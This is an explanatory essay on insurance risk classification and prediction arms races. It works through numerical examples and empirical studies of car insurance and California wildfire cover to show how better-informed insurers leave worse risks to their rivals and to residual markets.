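# Prediction arms races and who absorbs the residual risk

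## Risk classification, pooling and the risks left over

Risk classification means sorting customers into groups with similar expected losses in order to price or refuse them. A life insurer asks about age and smoking, a car insurer about the car and the driver's record, and a home insurer about brush near the house. When an insurer refuses a customer, another insurer or a public scheme takes on the risk, or the customer bears it.

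Insurers have always sorted, but their tools have changed. The 2023 draft revision of the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, the professional standard for American actuaries, credits machine learning, artificial intelligence and large new data sources with a significant impact on this work. An insurer that learns to tell good risks from bad ones better than its rivals can attract the good ones. If the rivals then buy better prediction of their own, a prediction arms race may follow, in which firms keep spending on prediction mainly to take customers from one another, or to avoid losing them, so that much of the spending cancels out. The worse-than-average risks that others must carry, once the better-informed firms have chosen their customers, are the residual risk. (Safety engineers use the same phrase for the danger that remains after precautions,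 which is a separate matter and better called remaining danger.)

### Expected loss, premium and risk class

A customer's expected loss is the average yearly cost of their claims, calculated by multiplying the chance of each possible loss by its size and adding the results. The American Academy of Actuaries' *On Risk Classification* (2011) calls this the expected cost.

Collision insurance pays for crash damage to the customer's own vehicle. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025), American owners of recent models made 5.9 claims a year for every 100 cars with this cover, and the average claim cost $10,267. The average loss was $604 a year per insured car, but it varied widely by type of car. It was about $380 for midsize station wagons, or 63% of the overall average, and about $1,680 for very large luxury cars, or 278%.

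An insurer usually sets a premium by starting with the expected loss and adding amounts for expenses and profit, for bad years, and for the possibility that it has misjudged the expected loss. That last amount can be large. When American insurers first sold long-term care cover, they had no claims history and had to estimate losses from sources such as nursing home records.

An insurer cannot observe a person's expected loss directly, only how often similar people have claimed. It therefore forms risk classes, groups whose members it believes have much the same chances and sizes of loss. A class has to be large enough for its average to be reliable and narrow enough for that average to fit everyone in it, and these aims conflict. An insurer with 10,000 cars in two classes has hundreds of claims a year to learn from. If it splits them into 2,000 classes, each holds five cars and, at the Institute's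 claim rate, would produce one claim every three or four years. The Actuarial Standards Board's 2005 standard leaves the balance to the actuary's judgment. It also lets actuaries use a characteristic that correlates with losses without showing that it causes them, which gives them a good deal of room for statistical prediction.

### One hundred drivers

Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers. Eighty are low-risk, with an expected loss of $500 a year each, and twenty are high-risk, with an expected loss of $1,500 each. Their expected losses total $70,000 a year. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, and has no expenses and seeks no profit, it breaks even on average by charging every driver $700.

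| | Drivers | Expected loss per driver | Price in one pool | Price by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 80 | $500 | $700 | $500 |
| High-risk | 20 | $1,500 | $700 | $1,500 |
| Total per year | 100 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Each of the eighty low-risk drivers pays $200 more than their expected loss, and each of the twenty high-risk drivers pays $800 less, which transfers $16,000 a year from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. The three-to-one gap between the groups is narrower than the gap between the Institute's station wagons and luxury cars.

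All insurance spreads the cost of bad luck. Even if all 100 drivers had an expected loss of $500, most would claim nothing in a given year and a few would claim thousands, and the premiums would spread those losses among them. The $700 price also spreads differences in expected loss, which exist before anyone has an accident. In disputes over risk classification, "pooling" nearly always means this second kind of spreading.

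### What better prediction can change

Suppose that insurers learn to tell the eighty low-risk drivers from the twenty high-risk ones. The effect depends on the rules of the market, and in the simplest case classification only moves cost from one person to another. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, set out the conditions for this case, which they call restrictive: everyone must buy cover, every contract offers the same full cover, and both insurers and drivers can see who is high-risk. Competition then drives prices to $500 for low-risk drivers and $1,500 for high-risk drivers. Claims still total $70,000 and everyone still has cover, but classification shifts $16,000 of the cost from low-risk to high-risk drivers, and a ban on it would shift that amount back.

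Such a transfer can still make people worse off. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) considers people who do not yet know which risk group they will fall into. With one pool, each pays $700. With class prices, each has an 80% chance of paying $500 and a 20% chance of paying $1,500. The average is still $700, but anyone who dislikes risk would prefer the single pool. The risk that new information will move a customer into a higher-priced class is called reclassification risk. People may prefer class prices if the high-risk group is also richer, because class prices then narrow the gap in wealth. In the paper's California wildfire data, however, households with incomes in the top tenth of the national distribution face about half the wildfire risk of those in the bottom four tenths.

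The gains and losses need not cancel exactly either. The American Academy of Actuaries reports that when life insurers split their "standard" class into a preferred class and a remainder, prices for the preferred class fell a good deal and prices for the remainder often hardly rose. It attributes this to the margin that insurers add for an unlucky mix of applicants when they cannot sort them. In the driver example, an insurer that feared drawing thirty high-risk drivers in every hundred would charge $800 instead of $700, and sorting would remove the need for that margin. The Academy is reporting an observation from practice and gives no figures, and its members earn their living by classification, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

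Prediction can also affect which insurer covers which drivers. If only one insurer can tell low-risk drivers from high-risk ones, it can charge the low-risk drivers less than $700 and still cover their claims. Using better information to attract low-risk customers out of a group that rivals charge a single price is called cream-skimming. *Cream Skimming* (Cather, 2018) uses a model to show how the less-informed insurer ends up with a growing percentage of high-risk customers. The drivers' risks have not changed, so the 100 drivers still cost $70,000 in total, now split between the two insurers.

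That total falls only if the losses themselves fall. Prevention is spending or effort that makes a loss less likely or smaller. Suppose a driving course costs $100 and cuts anyone's expected loss by a tenth, which saves $150 for a high-risk driver and $50 for a low-risk one. An insurer with a single pool might offer a discount equal to the average saving, $70, and nobody would take the course. If each class's discount matched its own saving, the twenty high-risk drivers would each gain $50 by taking the course, and together they would spend $2,000 to prevent $3,000 of claims. If the course cost $60, the pool discount would persuade all 100 drivers to take it, including the eighty low-risk drivers, who would each prevent only $50 of claims. Boomhower and Fowlie derive the general result that a price based on the average hazard leads low-risk households to invest too much in protection and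 high-risk households too little. Whether people respond to such prices in practice is an empirical question.

According to *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026), a law review article on American home insurance, insurers reduce, worsen and redistribute climate risk at the same time. An insurer may be right that roofs have become safer and still earn most of its profit from customers it took from a rival.

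### Two kinds of adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when an insurer attracts worse risks because its prices don't reflect something that its customers or competitors know. Treating these two cases as one causes a good deal of confusion.

In informational adverse selection, a firm ends up with worse risks because its customers know more than it does. Suppose that each of the 100 drivers knows their own risk, the insurer does not, and nobody has to buy. If the low-risk drivers will pay at most $650 for cover, all eighty drop out at a price of $700. The remaining twenty cost $1,500 each, so the price has to rise to $1,500. If the low-risk drivers would pay $750, everyone stays insured at $700. Whether private knowledge breaks up the pool therefore depends on how much people value cover. Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023) survey the large theoretical literature on this problem in *Adverse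 Selection in Insurance*. One remedy in that literature is to offer a choice between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Low-risk customers mind the gap in cover less, so they choose the partial policy, which reveals their risk to the insurer.

In competitive adverse selection, a firm ends up with worse risks because a rival knows more than it does. Some American life insurers kept charging smokers and non-smokers the same rates after most of their competitors had begun to offer non-smokers a discount, and the American Academy of Actuaries reports that they suffered significant adverse selection. Smokers had always known that they smoked, and the slower insurers could have asked them, so "knowing more" has to include making more use of information that anyone could get. A related problem in auctions is the winner's curse, in which a less informed bidder tends to win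 the customers that better-informed bidders did not want at that price.

Because the two kinds of adverse selection have different causes, better prediction affects them differently. As insurers in general learn more, customers have less private knowledge to exploit, so the informational kind should fade. The competitive kind can get worse over the same period if some insurers learn faster than others. In home insurance against wildfire and flood, Boomhower and Fowlie point out that insurers often know more about a property's hazard than its owner does, so the owner has little private information to trade on. But an insurer with a crude fire map can still lose its best customers to an insurer with a more detailed one.

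Some pools collapse even though members hide nothing and no rival is better at predicting risk. In the nineteenth-century assessment societies, members paid equal shares of a fixed sum whenever one of them died. Everyone could see that older members were more likely to die, but everyone paid the same, and the young were free not to join. As the members aged, the calls for money came more often, new applicants stayed away, and the shrinking membership paid more and more until the societies closed.

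### What no forecast removes

Residual risk, in the sense of worse risks that someone else must carry, also differs from the uncertainty in any forecast. An insurer could know every driver's expected loss exactly and still not know who will crash. At the Highway Loss Data Institute's rate, 100 cars produce an average of about six collision claims a year. If the claims are independent, chance alone typically moves that number by two or three, or about $25,000 on an expected bill of roughly $60,000. A larger pool reduces this variation relative to the bill, but better classification does not. Pooling also fails when one event, such as a wildfire, strikes many customers together, so insurers have to hold capital or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against such events.

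Finer classes also leave less data for estimating each class's risk. Boomhower and Fowlie warn that beyond some point, price differences may reflect statistical noise more than real differences in risk. A customer whom a model wrongly puts in a high-risk class may still have to find cover elsewhere.

### Who ends up with a declined risk

An insurer can decline a risk openly, by refusing it, or in effect, by quoting a price that sends the customer away.

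Customers priced out by one insurer usually go to a rival. Insurers differ a good deal in what they measure, so a customer who looks bad on one company's model may look ordinary on another's. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change* finds that firms in one large home insurance market use very different strategies for pricing wildfire risk. Switching can be good for the customer, but whether it is good for the rival depends on which model is right.

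When no ordinary insurer will take a customer, there may be a residual market, an insurer or scheme of last resort. California's is the FAIR Plan, which sells basic property cover. It had 645,987 policies in September 2025, up 169% in four years, according to the California FAIR Plan's *Key Statistics & Data*. The broadcaster KQED reports that its share of the state's homes has risen from under 2% to 5%. Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026) records a net loss of 4,951 residential policies in October 2026, the first monthly fall on record. A Bloomberg News analysis, published in Insurance Journal's *Even Low-Risk Homes Are Caught Up in California’s Climate Insurance Crisis* (2026), found that 14% of the plan's policies covered properties largely in urban zones with low fire risk. A residual market may also pass its losses on to private insurers.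 They can face assessments, or compulsory contributions, when the FAIR Plan runs short, and Stanford's *Interactive Maps* (2025) notes the concern that insurers will write fewer policies to avoid them.

Taxpayers also bear some of the residual risk, sometimes by design and sometimes because a government steps in after a disaster. The US federal flood insurance programme borrows from the Treasury when premiums fall short of claims. Lenders bear some of the risk too, though seldom by choice. If an uninsured house burns down and the owner stops paying the mortgage, the bank is left with a claim on a ruined building, so mortgage contracts normally require insurance.

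Any remaining loss falls on the person, who draws on savings, family or charity, or goes without. When liability cover is missing, the loss can fall on someone who had no part in the decision about cover, such as a pedestrian hit by an uninsured driver.

The example of the hundred drivers is simple, with one product and only two kinds of customer. Banks, share traders and employers also use prediction to choose whom to deal with, but it is unclear whether they too leave worse risks to less informed competitors. It is also unclear whether competing to predict losses leads firms to spend more or less on preventing them. If the residual risk keeps falling on people who cannot bear it, lawmakers have to decide when to make people with different risks share costs, through a pooling mandate such as a common price or compulsory purchase.

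## How a better-informed insurer leaves worse risks to its rivals

The insurer in the earlier example charges 100 drivers $700 each because it cannot tell the 80 low-risk drivers, with an expected loss of $500 each, from the 20 high-risk drivers, with an expected loss of $1,500 each. A rival buys data that separates the two groups, then offers cover to low-risk drivers for $550 and to high-risk drivers for no less than $1,500. Forty low-risk drivers switch and save $150 a year each. The other 40 do not shop around or do not think $150 is worth the trouble. All 20 high-risk drivers stay, so the first insurer's average cost rises from $700 to $833 per driver, even though no driver's expected loss has changed.

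### The old insurer's next four years

An insurer that looks only at its own accounts will probably raise its price to last year's average cost. Suppose it does this every year and half of its remaining low-risk drivers leave each time.

| Year | Price | Low-risk drivers | High-risk drivers | Average cost | Loss for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | 40 | 20 | $833 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $833 | 20 | 20 | $1,000 | $6,667 |
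| 3 | $1,000 | 10 | 20 | $1,167 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $1,167 | 5 | 20 | $1,300 | $3,333 |

The old insurer loses $23,000 in four years, because its price is always a year out of date and each increase leads more low-risk drivers to leave. The process ends when only the twenty high-risk drivers remain, each paying $1,500, or sooner if some low-risk drivers will not move at any price. Total claims stay at $70,000 a year. Once all eighty low-risk drivers have moved, the 100 drivers together pay $74,000, and the $4,000 above claims is the rival's profit.

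The rival can profitably attract low-risk drivers only because the single price overcharges each of them by $200. That $200 must cover both the rival's profit and the saving that persuades a driver to move. If no driver would move for less than $200, the rival could not win customers at a profit, and the pool would survive.

Cather builds his pooled-premium model on the same overcharge, adds customers who dislike risk, and works out when the low-risk ones will leave. He regards the old insurer's trouble as a by-product of ordinary competition, in which one firm's gain is another's loss. He also notes that low-risk customers tend to see their lower premiums as fairer, while high-risk customers tend to see their higher ones as unfair.

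An insurer that understood the process would set its price before losses appeared in its accounts. It would work out which drivers will still want its policy after the rival has made its offers, and charge what those drivers cost to insure. Economists first studied this calculation in auctions.

### Auctions in which one bidder knows more

Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber (1983), in *Competitive bidding and proprietary information*, analysed a sealed-bid auction in which one bidder knows more than the others about the object's value. The object is worth the same to everyone, and the highest bidder pays its own bid.

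Suppose the object is a tract of seabed with oil under it, equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $10 million. A naive uninformed bidder might offer the average value, $5 million. The informed bidder would then bid slightly more whenever the tract was worth more than $5 million, and stay out otherwise. The uninformed bidder would suffer the winner's curse, because it would win only the poor tracts, worth $2.5 million on average, and lose an average of $2.5 million on each.

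In equilibrium, where no bidder can do better by changing its own bid alone, the informed bidder offers half of what the tract is worth. The uninformed bidder picks a bid at random between zero and $5 million, so that the informed bidder cannot predict it and outbid it by a dollar. If the uninformed bidder bids $3 million, it wins only tracts worth less than $6 million, which are worth $3 million on average. Every other bid in its range also equals the average value of the tracts it would win, so it earns nothing on average. The informed bidder averages a profit of about $1.67 million per auction, at the seller's expense. Dubra (2004), in *A Correction to Uniqueness in “Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information”*, found and repaired a mistake in the original proof that this is the only equilibrium.

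Results from oil lease auctions fit the theory well. Hendricks, Porter and Wilson (1994), in *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder*, studied US government sales of offshore tracts next to known deposits. The owners of the neighbouring tracts knew the most about the geology. On tracts sold before 1970, neighbours who won got back about 180% of their bid on average, while other winners got back roughly what they had bid. A tract's eventual return also rose and fell with the highest bid from a neighbour, but was almost unrelated to the highest bid from other companies.

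In insurance the lowest price wins, so an insurer that quotes too little suffers the winner's curse. The customers it wins are disproportionately those a better-informed rival knew to be high-risk.

### One insurer buys a risk model

Boomhower, Fowlie, Gellman and Plantinga model this idea in home insurance in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change*. They consider a group of houses that look alike to ordinary insurers, such as those with the same wildfire score. Expected losses in the group are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, l*. Every owner must buy one policy, and insurers have no costs except claims. One large insurer starts with a fraction a of the customers and many small insurers split the rest, each with the same mix of risks. An owner changes insurer only to save more than a switching cost, d.

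Let l* be $1,000, a be 20% and d be $50. At first, no insurer can tell the houses apart, so competition holds the price at the average loss, $500. The large insurer then buys a risk model that gives the exact expected loss of each house.

For each house, the large insurer can now sensibly charge either $50 less than the uninformed insurers, which wins every customer with that expected loss, or $50 more, which keeps only the fifth who are already its customers. With the uninformed price still at $500, it undercuts on houses with an expected loss below $425, where the extra customers more than make up for the lower price. It charges the higher price on houses with expected losses from $425 to $550 and refuses the rest, because neither price would cover their expected losses. The customers left with the uninformed insurers cost $723 on average, so those insurers lose an average of $223 on each.

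So the uninformed insurers have to raise their price. At whatever price they choose, the large insurer takes every house whose expected loss is more than d × (1 + a)/(1 − a) below it, which here is $75. The uninformed insurers can therefore make money only on a narrow band of houses just below their price, and that band has to pay for all the houses above it. The losses above the price stay small enough only if the price is close to the top of the range. The two sides balance when the uninformed price is

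l* − d × √((1 + 3a)/(1 − a)),

which is $1,000 − $50 × √2, or about $929.

Once a rival can identify the good risks exactly, the price of a pooled policy depends on the worst risk in the pool, and the average loss does not appear in the formula. If the worst house in the group had an expected loss of $10,000 and the range still started at zero, the uninformed insurer would charge about $9,929.

The large insurer now charges $879 for every house with an expected loss below $854, and insures all of them. It charges its own customers $979 if their expected loss is between $854 and $979, and refuses anyone with a higher expected loss. The share of customers with the uninformed insurers drops from 80% to about 12%, and those customers' claims use up all of the $929 they each pay. The average price across all customers rises from $500 to about $888. Total losses are unchanged, so the additional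 $388 per customer is the large insurer's profit before it pays for the risk model. The paper proves that the average price rises for any values that meet its conditions, mainly that switching costs are not too large relative to the average loss.

Even the customers whom the large insurer wins are worse off. The owner of a house with an expected loss of $100 paid $500 before and pays $879 now, because an insurer that alone can recognise a good risk only needs to beat the price its rivals charge everyone. In the driver example, the low-risk drivers gained from moving because the rival offered $550, but it could have raised its price as the old insurer's climbed towards $1,500.

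The size of this rise depends on who moves first. In the model, the large insurer sees its rivals' single price before setting its own prices. If insurers instead quoted each customer once, in secret and with no switching costs, the auction result would apply in reverse, and the average price would be about $667. Customers would still pay on average $167 more than they cost to insure, and the informed insurer would still collect all of that difference. The model is probably closer to the Californian market, because insurers there file their pricing rules with a regulator and the filings are public.

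### What a price cap does

California's regulator must approve every change in home premiums, and in practice limits how far an insurer can raise its average price. Suppose it caps each insurer's average price at $800. Before any insurer had a risk model, the premium was $500 and the cap would have had no effect. Once the large insurer has its model, the uninformed insurers need to charge $929 but can charge only $800. At that price, the quarter of customers who come to them cost $870 on average, so these insurers lose an average of $70 per customer and leave the market.

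The large insurer then has no rivals. It makes the most profit by charging an average of $800, insuring every house with an expected loss below that, and refusing the others. Four owners in five pay $79 less than they would without the cap. The remaining fifth could have bought cover for between $879 and $979 without the cap. Now no ordinary insurer will cover them, and they have to turn to a residual market if there is one.

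A regulator can also drive out the uninformed insurers by letting their rival charge more. Suppose the large insurer gets permission to raise its average price after a bad fire year, but the others do not. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change* shows that the uninformed insurers then need a higher price too, so a price cap they could survive before may now force them to leave. This result is less secure than the first, because it rests on numerical calculations and fails when switching costs are very large.

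### When the information is imperfect

No wildfire model predicts each house's expected loss exactly. An appendix to the paper therefore assumes the large insurer has a cruder tool that sorts houses, with some errors, into a low-risk half and a high-risk half. The uninformed price then equals the average loss multiplied by the sum of 0.5 and the tool's accuracy. A tool that is right 80% of the time raises the uninformed price from $500 to $650 and the average price to $630. Perfect sorting into the same halves would raise them to $750 and $730.

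The large insurer therefore still leaves worse risks to its rivals when its tool makes errors, but the effect is smaller. It also wins some expensive houses that the tool has mislabelled. With a 20% share and a $50 switching cost, undercutting is profitable only if the tool is right more than 56% of the time. Below that, the large insurer does better by leaving its rivals' customers alone and charging its own customers $50 more.

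### When customers are slow to switch

Switching costs protect the uninformed insurers, as these results for the exact risk model show.

| Switching cost | Uninformed price | Average price | Customers with uninformed insurers | Large insurer's profit per customer in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $929 | $888 | 12% | $388 |
| $100 | $859 | $793 | 24% | $293 |
| $200 | $717 | $654 | 48% | $154 |

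Above about $333, the large insurer would no longer undercut the original $500 price, even for a house with no risk, because it would earn more by raising the price for its existing customers.

The realistic row depends on the market. For car insurance, the paper cites cost estimates of about $40 for switching and $35 to $170 for searching. For health insurance, it cites estimates of $300 to $600. Cream-skimming by price should therefore be easier in car insurance, although premiums and differences in expected loss are much larger in health insurance.

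The model also gives every customer the same switching cost, but real customers differ. Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* that high-risk drivers are more likely to change insurer, especially after an accident. An insurer that prices newcomers crudely would then face the winner's curse even if its low-risk customers stayed loyal.

### When several insurers are informed

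The large insurer's profit depends on no other insurer being as well informed. If two insurers both knew every expected loss, neither could charge its own customers much more than $50 above that loss without losing them to the other. The average price would fall back to between $500 and $550, with owners of low-risk houses paying little and owners of high-risk houses paying a lot. The uninformed insurers would do no better, since they would still win only the customers to whom both informed insurers had quoted higher prices. According to a footnote in the paper, informed rivals would push prices towards expected losses. So the average price rises only when a single insurer is informed, but the uninformed insurers get the worse risks in either case.

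In the worked example, better information is worth less to the large insurer when its share is 30% instead of 20%, with profit falling from $388 to $379 per customer in the group. The example therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the largest insurers buy better information because it is worth more to them. By the paper's formula, at a 20% market share the value of information rises with share only if the switching cost is above about $261. A simpler reason for a second insurer to hesitate is that its purchase would eliminate most of the profit it hoped to share.

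Real insurers usually know something about a driver's risk, but not everything. Cosconati and colleagues model this partial knowledge in Italian car insurance, where drivers must buy liability cover and insurers may not refuse them. They use 124,428 contracts that new customers signed in the province of Rome between 2013 and 2021, and treat the market as ten large insurers and one group of smaller ones. In their model, each insurer estimates a driver's expected loss with some error, and the typical size of that error varies by insurer. To guard against the winner's curse, each insurer then adjusts its estimate to account for the driver having accepted its price.

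They estimate that the two least precise insurers make typical errors about 50% larger than the most precise one, and that insurers with larger errors tend to have riskier customers, with a correlation of 0.78. When they simulate a market in which every insurer is as imprecise as the worst, the differences in customer risk between insurers almost vanish, so the sorting of drivers comes from differences in how much insurers know.

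The Italian estimates also show that less informed insurers tend to have lower costs of serving a customer, which lets them survive with worse risks. In the Californian model, all insurers have the same costs, and uninformed insurers can only raise their price or leave. The Italian cost finding is less certain than the sorting result because it compares only eleven insurers and depends on a rough calculation of the future profit from a new customer.

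Insurers may not use better information in their prices. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* models several insurers that know more than their customers, with some better informed than others. It finds equilibria in which insurers reveal what they know through their offers, and others in which they do not and the risks stay pooled. Insurers profit in all of these equilibria. The pooled equilibria are the clearest exception to the pattern, because insurers could use their information to separate good risks from bad but choose not to.

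### When customers can go without

The rise to $888 also depends on owners having to buy insurance at whatever price they are offered. This is roughly true of many homeowners, because mortgage lenders require them to be insured. Where it is not true, the result depends largely on what owners know about their own risk.

Suppose owners know no more about their own risk than the uninformed insurers do, which is plausible for wildfire, and will pay at most $700. That limit works like a price cap. The uninformed insurers cannot charge the $929 they need, so they leave, and the large insurer sells at $700 to everyone with an expected loss below that. Three in ten owners are left without cover. Some of them might learn from being refused that they are high-risk and become willing to pay more, and the large insurer could then sell to them.

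Now suppose instead that each owner knows their own expected loss and will pay up to $200 more than that. Even before anyone buys a risk model, this market suffers from informational adverse selection. Low-risk owners drop out, the price settles at $800, and the 60% of owners with expected losses below $600 have no insurance. An insurer that can recognise these owners can bring them back into the market by offering each a price they will accept. The uninformed insurers' price still climbs to about $929, because they are left with the same customers as in the previous case. The owners who had no insurance are now covered, although an insurer with no informed rival could charge each of them nearly the most they would pay and keep most of the gain.

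## Evidence that rival insurers are left with worse risks

If the models are right, an insurer that knows less than its rivals should end up with customers who cost more. A direct test would take customers who look alike to that insurer and compare the claims of those it kept with the claims of those a better-informed rival took. This requires claims records from both companies, and insurers treat their pricing strategies as trade secrets, as Cather notes. Cosconati and colleagues' analysis of Italian car insurance contracts comes closest to this test. The evidence from American car insurance, Californian wildfire cover and British annuities is less direct.

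### Credit scores in American car insurance

In the early 1990s, American car insurers began using parts of customers' credit records to help predict claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007), which enforces US consumer protection law, analyzed policy data for 2000 and 2001 from five insurers that together held 27% of the market. It found that scores based on these records predict claims effectively.

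Cather describes how the scores spread quickly as insurers copied the innovators to avoid losing their low-risk customers. By 2016, 95% of car insurers used them in states that allowed it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *5 reasons to embrace telematics for the connected* (2016). The same article claims that insurers without scores suffered adverse selection and then merged or "went out of business". This trade article cites no source for the claim, names no company and gives no figures, and it urges insurers to adopt the next innovation, driving monitors. Insurers also merge and close for many other reasons.

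PropertyCasualty360's *Party Time for Credit Scoring* (2007) pointed out that the FTC had little hard data on how much credit scoring had saved customers.

The speed of copying is weak evidence by itself. Insurers may have copied quickly because they feared losing their best customers, but they would also copy a good predictor to make their own prices more accurate. And if nearly all insurers copy within a few years, there are few slow ones left whose losses could be measured.

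### Driving monitors

The data on driving monitors are better. In 2008 Progressive, a large American car insurer, launched a programme in six states that recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving through a device plugged into the car. Rivals could not see the recordings. Some drivers used the device for only 30 days, and the safe ones then received a lasting discount. Progressive found that drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident.

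*Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018) traces how quickly rivals followed Progressive. Progressive's patents held them back at first, but a 2011 law made patents easier to challenge, and challengers overturned the main ones. Allstate started in one state in December 2010 and reached 47 by 2014. State Farm started in 2011 and reached 45 by 2014, and The Hartford and Liberty Mutual began in 2012. The four rivals took two to four years to respond, and the two largest needed about three more years to cover most of the country.

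Progressive earned wide margins on the good drivers it had identified. Claims from its safest group took 31 cents of each premium dollar, against about 64 cents across the industry. The Californian model predicts such margins when only one insurer can recognise good risks.

To see how those rivals fared, Reimers and Shiller tracked the profits of the 25 largest insurers from 2008 to 2014 in every state except Michigan, where the accounts were unreliable. Monitoring reached states in different years, so they could compare the same insurer's profits in states with and without monitoring. They measured profit as premiums minus claims and the cost of investigating and contesting claims.

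The first insurer to offer monitoring in a state raised its profit there by about 14%. Almost all of that gain disappeared once three or four others had entered, and the later entrants had no measurable gain. *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), the published version of the paper, also concludes that entry reduced the innovators' profits.

Profit at insurers without monitors fell by 0.8% of revenue after a rival launched one in the same state. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3.1% to a rise of about 1.5%, so the true effect may be zero. Profit on this measure averaged 35% of revenue, so the typical large rival did not suffer a ruinous loss.

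However, this method could easily have missed a small loss. In the same calculation, the first insurer's gain equaled 2.8% of its revenue. If it had a tenth of the market and took the whole gain from its rivals, they would lose about 0.3% of revenue on average, far too little for this method to detect.

The first insurer's revenue did not rise measurably either, but its costs fell by about 3.5 cents per premium dollar. It seems to have profited mainly by earning more on the drivers it insured, and perhaps also because monitored drivers took more care. Winning many customers from other companies seems to have contributed much less.

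These results are a poor guide to how credit scores affected insurers that were slow to adopt them. Drivers choose whether to accept a monitor, and only about 9% of eligible drivers had done so by 2014, whereas an insurer can look up a credit score for nearly every applicant. The data also leave out insurers below the top 25, which probably included some of the slowest adopters.

### Wildfire cover in California

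In *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change*, Boomhower, Fowlie, Gellman and Plantinga used the pricing rules that California's home insurers file with the state to work out what six insurers, which together had 45% of the market, would have charged for the same houses in 2021. They started with 100,000 houses in 400 zip codes exposed to wildfire and dropped about 4,600 with missing data or very high rebuilding costs. They assumed every owner was a married 45-year-old with no recent claims.

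They also obtained an estimate of each house's average yearly wildfire loss from CoreLogic, a data company whose model simulates thousands of possible years. The estimates averaged $303 but exceeded $1,300 for nearly 5% of the houses.

Before 2013, no large insurer in the state's regulated market used an outside company's wildfire ratings to set prices or refuse customers. By 2019, insurers with about 68% of the market rated wildfire risk in some way, but their precision varied widely. AAA Southern California used 19 classes, while State Farm divided the state into squares one kilometre across, almost 12,000 of which contained houses in the sample.

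State Farm's classes explained 82% of the differences in modelled loss between houses. AAA Southern California's explained 13%, although one passage of the paper gives 16%. The comparison somewhat overstates State Farm's advantage, because State Farm uses CoreLogic's model, along with a competing one.

| Insurer | Differences in modelled loss that its classes explain | Rise in its premium per extra $1 of modelled loss | Extra modelled loss of houses it would win from State Farm |
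|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 82% | $1.10 | – |
| Liberty Mutual | 47% | $2.46 | $82 a year |
| USAA | 43% | $2.17 | $139 a year |
| Allstate | 18% | $2.87 | $116 a year |
| Nationwide | 16% | $3.42 | $76 a year |
| AAA Southern California | 13% | no reliable estimate | $97 a year |

#### Prices that rise faster than cost

The paper estimates that if all insurers had the same information, premiums should rise by $1.00 to $1.18 for each extra dollar of modelled loss from one risk class to the next. The extra 18 cents pays for capital or reinsurance against bad fire years. It is a generous allowance because it assumes a larger share of the high-risk areas than any insurer has.

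In the simplest version of the calculation, Allstate's premiums rose by $2.57 for each extra dollar of modelled loss, and Nationwide's by $3.82. In a version that allows for differences between zip codes, State Farm's prices for the same groups of houses rose by only $0.83 and $0.96 respectively. The table uses a further method that corrects for classes with few sampled houses, so that insurers with hundreds or thousands of classes can be compared with the rest.

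For houses with low fire scores, Allstate, Nationwide and State Farm all charged roughly the average cost of the class. In the riskier classes, State Farm mostly continued to do so, but Allstate charged enough to cover the modelled cost of about nine houses in ten, and Nationwide charged slightly more. An insurer that expected to win mainly the worst houses in each class would set prices as Allstate and Nationwide did.

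In 2021 Allstate and Nationwide also did not offer new policies to most houses with a fire score above 30 out of 100, while State Farm accepted far more of them. Some houses that insurers avoid end up with California's insurer of last resort.

AAA Southern California is an exception. It had the crudest classes, yet its premiums did not rise with modelled loss and may have fallen, although 19 classes are too few for a firm estimate. Its parent group had 6.9% of the state's market but only 0.2% in the riskiest fifth of zip codes, so it had less reason to guard against being left with worse risks.

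The paper also calculates what would happen to an insurer that ignored its disadvantage. This insurer groups houses by CoreLogic's fire scores and charges each group its average loss. Its only rival groups houses by kilometre square, and customers switch only if they save $500. The insurer using fire scores loses $14 per customer on houses with scores up to 20, and $575 per customer on houses with scores above 90. To break even on houses scoring above 90, it would have to charge about $9,400, more than ten times their average loss of $871, and it would keep about one customer in a thousand.

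#### Who would win which houses

The prices come from real filings, but insurers don't reveal which houses they cover, so the split of customers is simulated. The simulation includes only State Farm and one other insurer, and assigns each house to whichever charges less. The houses that the other insurer wins are then compared with the houses in the same risk class that it loses.

Modelled losses were about 50% higher (an approximate reading of an estimate on a logarithmic scale) on the houses Allstate won than on similar-looking houses that went to State Farm. In dollars, the gap was $116 a year, or 38% of the average modelled loss. The other four insurers also won riskier houses than they lost, and each of the five won roughly half the market.

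Insurers with cruder classes did not always have larger gaps. USAA had the largest dollar gap despite fairly good classes, while Nationwide had the smallest despite poor ones. Nationwide's very steep prices probably drove away many of the houses that would have lost it the most money.

The simulation first assumes that every owner picks the cheaper insurer, but real owners are much less attentive. The cheapest and most expensive of the six insurers differed by almost $1,500 for the average house, yet historically only about 8% of customers cancelled their policies each year. When the simulation assumed that owners would switch insurers only to save more than $500, the gap between the houses Allstate won and lost shrank by about 60%. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure, though it could grow as more owners switch over the years.

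When all six insurers competed at once, the gap remained for Allstate, USAA, Liberty Mutual and AAA Southern California, but disappeared for Nationwide, which won only 3% of the houses with high fire scores. Nationwide and Allstate also sort houses in similar ways, and Nationwide's gap returned when Allstate was removed from the market.

#### Other explanations for the steep prices

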